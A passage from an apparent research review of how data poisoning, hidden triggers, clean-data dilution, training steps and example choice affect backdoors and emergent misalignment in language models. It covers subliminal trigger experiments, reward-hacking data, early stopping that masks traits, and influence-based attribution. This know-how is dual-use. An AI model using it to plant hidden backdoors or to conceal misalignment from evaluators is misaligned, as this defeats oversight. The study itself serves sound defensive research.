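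These runs also separate the effect of the number of poisoned lists from the effect of their share. About 2,000 poisoned lists were enough for every run to exceed the control rates, whether they made up 1.8% of 100,000 lists or 0.67% of 300,000. This is consistent with the attack needing a minimum number of poisoned lists. Above that minimum, more poison could weaken the attack. The rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each. In sets of about 30,000, between 750 and 3,000 poisoned lists had a weak effect that did not appear in some runs, and 250 had no effect.

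Clean data did not strengthen every kind of poison. Risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data, and the effect of dilution depended on whether the harmful examples carried a trigger. After training on 1,500 harmful examples with no trigger, the model gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 general instructions lowered this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%, though questions closer to the training data might still have brought out the trait. When the harmful examples carried an inoculation prompt, the same number and share of them left a strong backdoor after dilution, with misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time under that prompt.

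### Handwritten digits

The effect also occurs outside language models, in an image classifier. The researchers fine-tuned a small network that already recognised handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. The training set also held 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch made the network mistake those other digits for a 7, even though none of the training images of those digits was labelled as 7.

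The effect appeared in 9.8% of patched images. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%, even though the network was trained on each poisoned image fewer times. Every run lasted 1,500 steps, so each poisoned image was used about 38 times without the clean images and about 8 times with them.

On the digits 0 to 4, which had been poisoned, the network trained without clean data called almost every patched image a 7, but it also called 83.5% of unpatched images a 7. Adding clean images removed the error on unpatched digits and kept it on patched ones. It also made the patch cause the same error on kinds of digit that had not been poisoned.

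### Which clean examples have this effect

The effect depends on both the trigger and the similarity of the clean data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, from above 90% in some. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also gave 0%. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

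The strength of a trait can depend on which clean examples are used, and a dose reported only as a number and a share omits this. In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers kept the same 194 poisoned examples at a 20% share and changed only the clean ones. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 15.7% when the clean examples were answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with maths problems. In the bird-name experiment, the persona appeared most often when the clean examples were modern names for the same species that the archaic names described. It appeared in 60.1% of Qwen's answers and 74.3% of Gemma's, compared with 39.8% and 32.0% when the clean examples were names from Audubon's book that are still in use.

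The trigger may not always have to appear in the training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry far more information than the numbers alone.

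In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data hardly mattered, which seems at odds with the importance of clean data here. But their poisoned examples displayed the behaviour openly, so a model could learn it from those examples alone. Their main fine-tuning test also included a refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, so every run of that test contained the contrast between the two, however much other data surrounded it.

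### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting a line to data that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occurs together with the trigger (the name Michael). Either could account for the trait. Let t be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger, and give the trait a strength of 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The fit then minimises

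n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q × n_c)t² + c × g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples. The n_c clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so any trait attributed to the task counts as an error on them. The factor q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c are the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, measured in equivalent numbers of examples. The model assumes that c is much larger than a, because the trigger name is a small part of the prompt and making the answer depend on it takes a larger change to the weights.

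At the minimum, (a + q × n_c)t = c × g = n_p(1 − t − g). The test questions contain the name but no number lists, so only g affects the answers. Solving for g gives the fraction of the trait that appears, which the researchers call L:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The student associates thirty times as much of the trait with the task as with the name. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. The student then associates about 67 times as much of the trait with the name as with the task.

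In this model, the number of poisoned examples sets a ceiling on L of 1/(1 + c/n_p), and the amount of similar clean data determines how close L comes to it. The ceiling is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.21 for 400. If the behaviour appears only above some value of L, a small enough number of poisoned examples will not produce it, however much clean data is added. When the total number of examples is fixed, L is near zero if almost none or almost all of them are poisoned, and highest in between, as in the experiments. With q = 1, L peaks at a 50% poisoned share, while the observed peaks were at 30% or 35%. This mismatch means little because L barely changes over that range, from 0.81 at 30% to 0.83 at 50%. The model's value of 0.76 is close to the measured 72.0%, but this isn't evidence for the model, since nobody fitted the constants to the data.

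*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis that also uses ridge regression, finds another way a larger poisoned share can backfire. Raising the share can decrease the weight on a strong trigger, though it can increase the weight on a weak one.

Better evidence for the explanation comes from the internal activity of two of the Qwen students. The researchers measured how far training had shifted each student's activity in the direction that an instruction to speak German shifts it in the original model. In the student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from others. In the student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it was 600 units for Michael and close to zero for others. Training on poisoned lists alone had therefore given the first student a slight leaning towards German that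 its answers did not reveal.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula cannot explain why large amounts of poisoned data work without clean data. It keeps L below about 0.03 in that case, however many poisoned examples there are, yet Gemma learned the switch from 50,000. Both models also learned it from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when the researchers added the name after the teacher had written the lists. The formula also doesn't account for batches. For the misaligned teacher, going from 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists to 150,000 of each should raise L from 0.75 to 0.98 with the same illustrative constants, but misalignment fell from 70% to 26%.

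It also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns each batch's error into a change in the weights. The successful runs used AdamW, which adapts the size of the change for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the plain method also failed to transfer a preference for cats, even when both optimisers reached a similar training error. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference with the plain method in a 160-million-parameter model by using a much higher learning rate. The failures may therefore reflect too little effective training rather than a need for AdamW.

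It is an open question how far these results extend to deployed models. The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets and chose most of the triggers themselves. For the number lists, they ruled out extra training steps as an explanation only at the two ends of the dilution curve, although the reward-hacking and digit experiments avoid this problem by keeping the number of steps constant. Nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA. In the nine Gemma runs that changed every weight, the student always learned to answer Michael in German at first, but in six of them the behaviour later disappeared as training continued on the same data.

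## Are training steps the real dose?

Training steps alone are not the dose. Models have trained on poisoned data for thousands of steps without acquiring the intended trait. The effect of a given number of steps also depends on batch size, learning rate and data order. Steps still matter, because a broad trait can appear after a model has mostly learned its narrow task. How well the model fits the harmful data is probably a better guide than the step count, though it sometimes fails too.

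### Stopping before the trait appears

The best evidence that training steps are the real dose comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which tracks emergent misalignment throughout training. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in batches of 128, for one epoch of about 43 steps. They trained matching copies on secure code as controls. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as how far a model's average score fell below its control's.

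Five of the 12 models, mostly large ones, became misaligned in at least one of two runs with different random seeds. For each run that produced misalignment, the researchers found the last saved copy that did not score significantly worse than its control. They measured how much of the insecure-code task that copy had learned.

| Run | Last safe step | Examples seen by then | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
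| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by their last safe step. A developer who stopped there would have kept most of the skill without measurable misalignment. But that step varied more than fourfold between models, and it differed twofold between the Qwen3-235B runs, which used the same data.

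A "safe" copy may still be somewhat misaligned, because the label means only that its difference from the control was not statistically significant. One finished run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its control and counted as unaffected, while a Qwen3-235B run that scored only 1.02 points below counted as misaligned because its estimate was more certain. The trait may therefore grow before the test detects it, much as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o rose while the misalignment score was still zero.

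The researchers also gave early-stopped copies of two models system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. With a prompt telling it to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to its control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). Under several of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and far above the control (21% to 27%). In Qwen, stopping early seems to have hidden a trait that had already formed.

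Bad medical advice produced misalignment much earlier. All 12 models became misaligned. For 11 of them, the last safe copy came at steps 1 to 4, and the other had no safe copy. By then, the training error had gone through only 38.6% of its eventual fall, on average. The sentence test covers harm and human safety, so reckless medical advice is closer to its subject matter than insecure code is.

The choice of test can also change when the effect appears to start within a single run. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, the model's truthfulness had begun to decline by about step 3, but its sentence completions passed as safe until step 36.

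### What a single epoch cannot separate

Every example in the insecure-code runs was harmful, so a change in the share of harmful examples can't explain why the trait appeared partway through training. But within a single epoch, the number of distinct harmful examples the model has seen and its total exposures to them also rise with every step.

Stopping DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 is almost the same as training it for one epoch on a smaller set of 1,024 examples. The main possible difference is that the learning rate might fall further by the end of a complete short run. The early-stopping result could therefore mean that eight steps are too few for misalignment, or that 1,024 distinct examples are too few.

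Training on the same 1,024 examples for five epochs could show whether the number of steps or the number of distinct examples matters. This would take 40 steps, close to the length of the original run. If the model became as misaligned as it did after 40 steps of new examples, repetition would be enough, and steps or exposures would be the better measure of dose. If it stayed aligned, the number of distinct examples would matter.

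### Packing poison into batches

Souly and colleagues provide some evidence that separates the effect of training steps from the effect of the number of poisoned examples. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B with poisoned data that taught it to switch to German. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth).

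At a given density, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples regardless of how often poisoned batches appeared. At higher densities, it needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer steps.

A batch of 1,024 sequences contains about 102 poisoned sequences at 10% density and 512 at 50%. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the denser batches would need a fifth as many poisoned updates. If only the number of poisoned updates mattered, they would need the same number, and so five times as many poisoned examples. Needing only slightly fewer updates is closer to the second pattern.

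Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. One likely reason is that the errors on all examples in a batch are computed with the same weights, so the hundredth poisoned example mostly repeats the first one's correction. An example in the next batch can correct the error that remains after the update. The researchers leave their suggestion for further study and expect real attacks to have too few poisoned examples per batch for it to matter.

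When poisoned examples rarely share a batch, there are nearly as many poisoned updates as poisoned examples. The language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo used a batch size of 1, so the 50 to 90 poisoned examples the model needed were also 50 to 90 poisoned updates. The nearly constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors could therefore be a nearly constant number of poisoned updates.

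The number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues don't fit that rule. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with batches of 256 but not with batches of 16, even though the smaller batches gave more training steps and more steps that included poison. Over ten epochs, batches of 16 give about 62,800 steps, roughly 4,800 of them with poison, while batches of 256 give about 3,900 steps, roughly 2,800 of them with poison.

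The two experiments used very different densities of poison. Pythia's poisoned batches each held at least a hundred examples that openly showed the behaviour, so adding more to each batch had little further effect. The smallest batches of number lists usually held no poison at all, and each poisoned list carried only a faint signal. A run of clean updates may have erased what one poisoned list taught before the next one arrived, although Clarke and colleagues did not test this explanation.

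### Repeated and new examples at equal steps

Clarke and colleagues also held the number of steps nearly constant while changing almost everything else. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German in these runs, all of which used a batch size of 128.

| Distinct poisoned lists | Clean lists | Passes through the data | Steps | Poisoned exposures | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
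| 5,000 | 0 | about 210 | 8,210 | about 1,050,000 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 7,820 | 1,000,000 | at most 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | about 7,800 | 1,000,000 | at most 2.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 8,210 | 50,000 | 72.0% and 76.7% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 8,204 | 50,000 | 84.0% |

The first row is the control for the main dilution experiment. It failed in all three runs, even though every update used only poisoned lists and the model saw each list about 21 times as often as in the mixture.

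When Qwen was trained without clean data, replacing repeated lists with new ones did not help it learn the backdoor. Even a million distinct lists produced almost no German, although that was a single run and training at such high poisoned shares was close to unstable. The 100,000-list runs produced a few German answers, but these were about as common with names absent from the training data as with Michael, so they do not indicate even a weak backdoor.

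The last two rows show that, with clean data present, repeated examples worked about as well as new ones. Poisoning worked even when the model trained on each poisoned list only once. Each run's rate comes from 50 answers and each average from three runs, so the small difference between the rows may be partly chance.

In Gemma's runs without clean data, by contrast, repeating examples could not replace adding new ones, perhaps because a small set has too little variety for the model to learn what the examples have in common.

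None of these comparisons supports the idea that the number of training steps alone is the dose. But they all involve a trait hidden in lists of numbers, which is much harder to learn than openly bad advice. Repetition could work much better for insecure code or wrong medical answers, where each example shows the fault. The five-epoch test on 1,024 insecure-code examples would check this.

### The size of each step

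A step count also doesn't measure the size of each update. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, varying the learning-rate multiplier in OpenAI's service from 1 to 16. The language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting but needed 90 at the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

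The required number of poisoned examples therefore varies, even for one model and one behaviour. The number of poisoned updates multiplied by the learning rate also varies. If it were constant, a learning rate 16 times as high would have cut the requirement from 90 examples to about six.

The learning rate does not always have such a strong effect. In the test on three copies of Pythia from different points in pretraining, Souly and colleagues first used one low rate for all of them. When they restored each copy's original rate, the backdoor still formed after roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches, though the results were noisier for the earliest copy, which had the highest rate.

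*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that lowering the learning rate had a large effect on a broad trait, misalignment, in GPT-4o. The researchers could not stop training early because OpenAI's service does not release copies of the model from the middle of training, so they cut the learning rate to 0.03 times its original value. The gap in alignment score between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the insecure-code model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task.

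The harmful examples were the same at both rates, and presumably so was the number of steps. The two models would therefore have received the same dose, whether measured by the number of harmful examples, their share of the data or the number of training steps, yet their misalignment differed about fourfold. The researchers tried only one reduced rate, so their result does not show how misalignment changes between the two rates.

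### Order and recovery

Two runs with the same examples and the same number of steps can also differ in when the harmful examples appear. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama by placing the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning, placing them at the end, or spreading them throughout. Spreading them throughout worked best, though placing them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples. Placing them at the start was mostly ineffective because later clean training wore the backdoor away.

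The result was less expected with only 20 poisoned examples, which could leave some backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. The researchers infer that the clean examples had made the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end of a set of 1,000 than at the end of a set of 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation for the effect, which contrasts with the Pythia result, where four times as much clean pretraining gave no protection.

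The learning-rate schedule affects how much the poison's position in training matters. When the rate fell steadily towards zero, poison at the end of fine-tuning became ineffective because the last updates were too small to teach the behaviour. Poison spread evenly through training worked about as well as it had at a constant rate.

Undoing a trait can take far fewer clean steps than the harmful ones that created it, whereas we might expect it to take about as many if steps were the dose. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps, although the advice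 had nothing to do with code.

That recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely than the one retrained on secure code to keep writing insecure code. Unrelated clean data may therefore suppress the broad trait while leaving more of the narrow habit in place, and neither score rules out conditional misalignment.

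The speed of such a recovery can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and five training steps on the safe answers (40 examples) sharply reduced this. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had made it immune.

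The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. This may be partly because longer answers give each step more tokens of clean training, but Rao and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They studied one model, mostly with financial advice. Their result is a reason to check whether answer length contributed to GPT-4o's recovery, though it doesn't refute that recovery.

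### How well the model fits the harmful data

A measure based on what the model has learned might avoid some of these problems. The natural candidate is the loss on the harmful answers, which is low when the model gives those answers a high probability. A larger learning rate, more epochs or more steps will usually lower the loss, so it can combine their effects in one number.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared this error with broad misalignment in two Qwen models and Phi-4. They trained the models on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training error, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would add about as much misalignment as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5. This could help explain why insecure code produced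 misalignment so late, if the error was still falling after the models had mostly learned the task.

Error and steps normally change together during a run, so the researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps per run, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or moved up and down in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower error and better broad alignment than the other, which would contradict the link between lower error and worse broad alignment.

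With 24 test questions, the gaps in such pairs reached 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest gap was about four points, so most of the apparent exceptions were probably noise. No schedule produced a model that fit the harmful advice equally well but was clearly better aligned.

Across runs, the correlation between the error and the alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour but only 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions, so the error accounts for about 71% of the variation in the score between runs on the first set and 26% on the second. Many schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar errors, so the experiment covered a narrower range of training paths than the variety of schedules suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran it on one model and one dataset.

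A model can fit its training data well without acquiring the trait. In the software-agent experiments, runs with almost equal training errors had very different success rates. In the number-list control, about 210 passes through the same 5,000 poisoned lists should have fitted them very closely, yet the model never answered in German. A model can lower its error by memorising particular answers or by learning a rule that applies only to prompts like those in training, and neither has to change how it answers other questions.

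The GPT-4o result at the reduced learning rate is harder to interpret. Training at that rate preserved nearly all of the model's skill at writing insecure code but removed most of its misalignment, so skill at the task was clearly a poor measure of the dose. The model's error on the insecure code could still have been higher than at the original rate, which would agree with what Zhang and colleagues found.

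Measuring the error on harmful examples held out of training would help to separate memorising from learning the general pattern. Comparing runs that have the same held-out error but differ in the number of harmful examples, their share of the data, or the number of training steps would show whether any of these has a separate effect. Even if the error were the best predictor, it would not replace the other measures, because a developer can work out a number or a share before training. A developer can measure the error only during or after training, and only on examples already identified as harmful.

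## Do all harmful examples count equally?

Harmful examples do not count equally. Two training sets with the same number and share of them can produce very different rates of broad misalignment, depending on the subject, the format and the particular examples chosen. The effect of an example also varies between models. The number or share of harmful examples is therefore useful as a measure of dose only within one dataset.

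### Tracing misalignment back to single examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure the difference, but a dataset of 6,000 examples would then need 6,000 training runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses a shortcut called an influence function. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one epoch on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and then took these steps:

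1. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions from the fine-tuned model, and a judge model scored how aligned each answer was.
2. They calculated which change in the weights would make the misaligned answers more likely and the aligned ones less likely. Comparing only answers to the same question kept out features that all answers share, such as being in English.
3. For each training example, they calculated which change in the weights would make the model fit that example better.
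4. They compared the two changes. An example has high influence if fitting it moves the weights in the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely.

In symbols, the influence of example m is −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m, where φ measures misalignment, ℓ_m is the model's error on example m, and ∇ denotes a quantity's slopes with respect to each weight. H describes how the slopes of the total training error change as the weights move. At the end of ideal training, these slopes are all zero. Giving example m a little extra importance, ε, adds ε∇ℓ_m to them, and the weights must shift by −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_m to bring them back to zero. Multiplying that shift by the slopes of φ gives the change in misalignment.

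H has an entry for every pair of weights, so the researchers had to approximate it. A simpler version, which ignores H and measures only how closely the two directions agree, did almost as well. Training rarely ends exactly where all the slopes are zero, so the researchers also tested the scores by removing the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retraining the model 12 times for each condition.

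### The same number with different effects

After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The three reduced sets each contained 4,720 examples, all harmful, so the number and share of harmful examples, the training steps and the exposures were the same.

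The researchers also sorted the data by influence and trained on one tenth at a time. The top tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. Changing the number of examples had a much smaller effect over a wide range. A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced about as much misalignment as all 5,900, although 1% was too little. Because adding examples beyond 295 made so little difference, the fact that removing a random 20% had little effect is only weak evidence that examples are interchangeable on average.

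Even the least influential examples made the model misaligned when it trained on them alone, yet removing them from the full set increased misalignment. The effects of harmful examples therefore don't simply add up. Perhaps the weaker examples change the weights in slightly different directions and so dilute the effect of the stronger ones, as clean data can. Part of the difference in misalignment also comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. After training on only the least influential 20%, it gave bad advice in its training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

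Reading an example is not a reliable way to tell how much it will contribute to misalignment. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, captured some of the differences between examples, but removing those it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. A judge model tended to rate influential examples as more overconfident and more plainly wrong. These links were moderate, and selecting data by the judge's ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

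The most influential examples also differ between models, although every model became misaligned on the same datasets. When the researchers trained the same model with different random seeds, the influence rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Influence scores from Qwen and Llama models were therefore less useful than OLMo's own scores for filtering OLMo's data.

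### Subject and explicitness

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tests whether more explicit harm makes a stronger dose. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets for one epoch each, and had the training answers rated separately for how explicit the harm was. The misalignment rates are averages for the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model.

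| Harmful data | Examples | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 7,049 | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | about 6,000 | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | about 6,000 | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Among the three kinds of advice, misalignment fell as the harm became more explicit. The medical set is about 17% larger than the others, but even if misalignment grew in proportion to the number of examples, a financial set of that size would produce a rate of only about 16%. The financial and sports sets are about the same size, yet one produced twice as much misalignment as the other. Each result comes from one training seed, but in a smaller Qwen model, three runs on the medical data had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so gaps of seven or eight points are probably real.

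The training method also changed how strongly the same data affected the model. After LoRA training on insecure code, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too few adjustable weights to build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it reuses an existing bad persona.

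Which dataset seems strongest also depends on the behaviour tested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same training settings. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. They also asked the models the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment.

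Two measures of harm, the average increase in misbehaviour and the rate of misbehaviour on the standard questions, ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. Sycophantic answers and made-up facts caused similar average increases, 0.33 and 0.31, but their rates on the standard questions were 17% and 8%. Incorrect financial advice had a higher rate, 18%, but less than half the average increase of either. Insecure code and a set of flawed maths answers both had a rate of zero on those questions, yet the code increased discrimination by 0.18 and the maths increased deception by 0.31. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, but these figures average over eight models.

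### The same content in another format

The gap between health advice and code in GPT-4o could come from the subject or from the form of the answers. To separate the two, Li and colleagues rewrote datasets of bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes as programming tasks, and insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. For example, a medical answer about blood donation became code for checking whether someone could donate.

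The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions for every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5%. Format therefore accounts for a large part of how much misalignment an example produces, but the rewriting sometimes changed the content too. In one advice version of an insecure-code example, the assistant also dismisses the safer option as fussy, which makes the bad attitude more obvious than the code alone does.

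The test questions were ordinary chat, so the code-format data may have caused misalignment that appears mainly in coding contexts. The models' internal activity is consistent with the format changing what they learned. Li and colleagues found the direction in each model's activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions for medical advice and artistic tastes had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical, compared with only 0.46 for medical advice and its code version.

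### Tokens, loss or influence?

Counting tokens instead of examples corrects for differences in length, but in the bad-advice experiments, length poorly predicted an example's influence. A token count would therefore not explain most of the differences in influence between examples.

The loss on an individual example was also a poor predictor. Drake and Eberstadt had more success measuring whether a bad persona helps the model fit the data. They pushed each fully fine-tuned model's activity along its misalignment direction and measured how steeply the training error changed. The slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine, which ranks the datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates. A random ordering of four datasets would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the slope for bad medical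 advice was small even though the advice caused about as much misalignment as in the larger model.

Estimated influence comes closest to measuring the strength of a single example. It worked about as well when the researchers calculated it from only half of the test questions. Summing the influence scores would not give a reliable total dose, because the effects of examples do not simply add up. The scores also vary between models, and calculating them requires a model that has already become misaligned. Influence is more useful for checking whether two sets of equal size are equally strong.

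### Forecasting misalignment from the data

A developer would prefer to know how strongly a dataset will affect a model before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can be predicted, using 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would increase the misbehaviour by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless data usually does. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts in open conversation.

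The researchers scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which misbehaviour increased than to one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored 0.48 to 0.65 when asked directly, while the researchers' own system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. Misbehaviour increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, and the system's average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for forecasting 22% every time. The system has predictive skill, but it would still miss many cases.

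One language model samples the dataset and reports each bad pattern, with an estimate of how many examples show it. A second model then rates the data from 0 to 100 on four points: whether it teaches a consistent bad character, how coherent and deliberate the bad behaviour is, how broad an attitude it reflects, and the dose, which Chen and colleagues define as the prevalence or strength of the corrupting examples.

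The coherence ratings are the only ratings used in the forecast. A statistical model combines them with how often the misbehaviour increased in other training runs and how often the target model showed it before training. The dose rating isn't used directly, but the prevalence estimates in the first model's report could affect the coherence ratings. Without any ratings of the data, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.74.

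Dose could still matter even though the dose rating was left out. Every dataset had 1,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples never varied independently of their share. By design, 22 of the 32 datasets were either entirely harmful or entirely clean, which left little variation in dose to learn from. In one series, the researchers mixed sycophantic answers into ordinary conversations at shares of up to 50%. Increases in misbehaviour became only slightly more common as the share rose.

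The benchmark also supports the finding that an example's strength depends on the model. In the runs used to build the forecaster, differences between datasets explained about 33% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained about 19%. Another 40% came from a combination of noise and how specific models responded to specific datasets.

### Comparing thresholds

Harmful datasets differ in strength, so comparing their thresholds cannot establish whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters. Suppose one team finds 22% misalignment after training on 7,000 bad medical answers, and another finds 14% after training on 6,000 bad financial answers mixed with clean data. The clean data need not explain the lower rate, because Drake and Eberstadt found about the same two rates with no clean data in either set. Comparing the 100 wrong answers that lowered honesty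 in Llama with the 1,500 that had no measured effect in GPT-4o has the same problem, and the models and tests also differed.

A fair comparison of the number of harmful examples with their share of the training data has to keep the examples' source and format constant, along with the model, training method and test. Dilution is the safest design because it reuses the same harmful examples. When the number has to change, researchers can draw examples at random from one pool, but small samples will vary more in average strength. If the pool is large, this variation is about ten times as large with 50 examples as with 5,000, so a study of small doses needs several draws as well as several training seeds.

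Poisoned examples for a simple backdoor all show the same behaviour after the same trigger, so they are probably more interchangeable than pieces of bad advice are. This may be one reason the number of poisoned examples alone predicts backdoors so well.

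## Do larger models and corpora need a larger dose for a broad trait?

Larger models do not seem to need a larger dose. When models of different sizes train on the same harmful examples, the larger ones often end up at least as misaligned as the smaller ones, although the pattern depends heavily on the dataset. Much less is known about larger corpora. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents create a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have run the matching experiment for a broad trait.

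### Larger models learn poison faster

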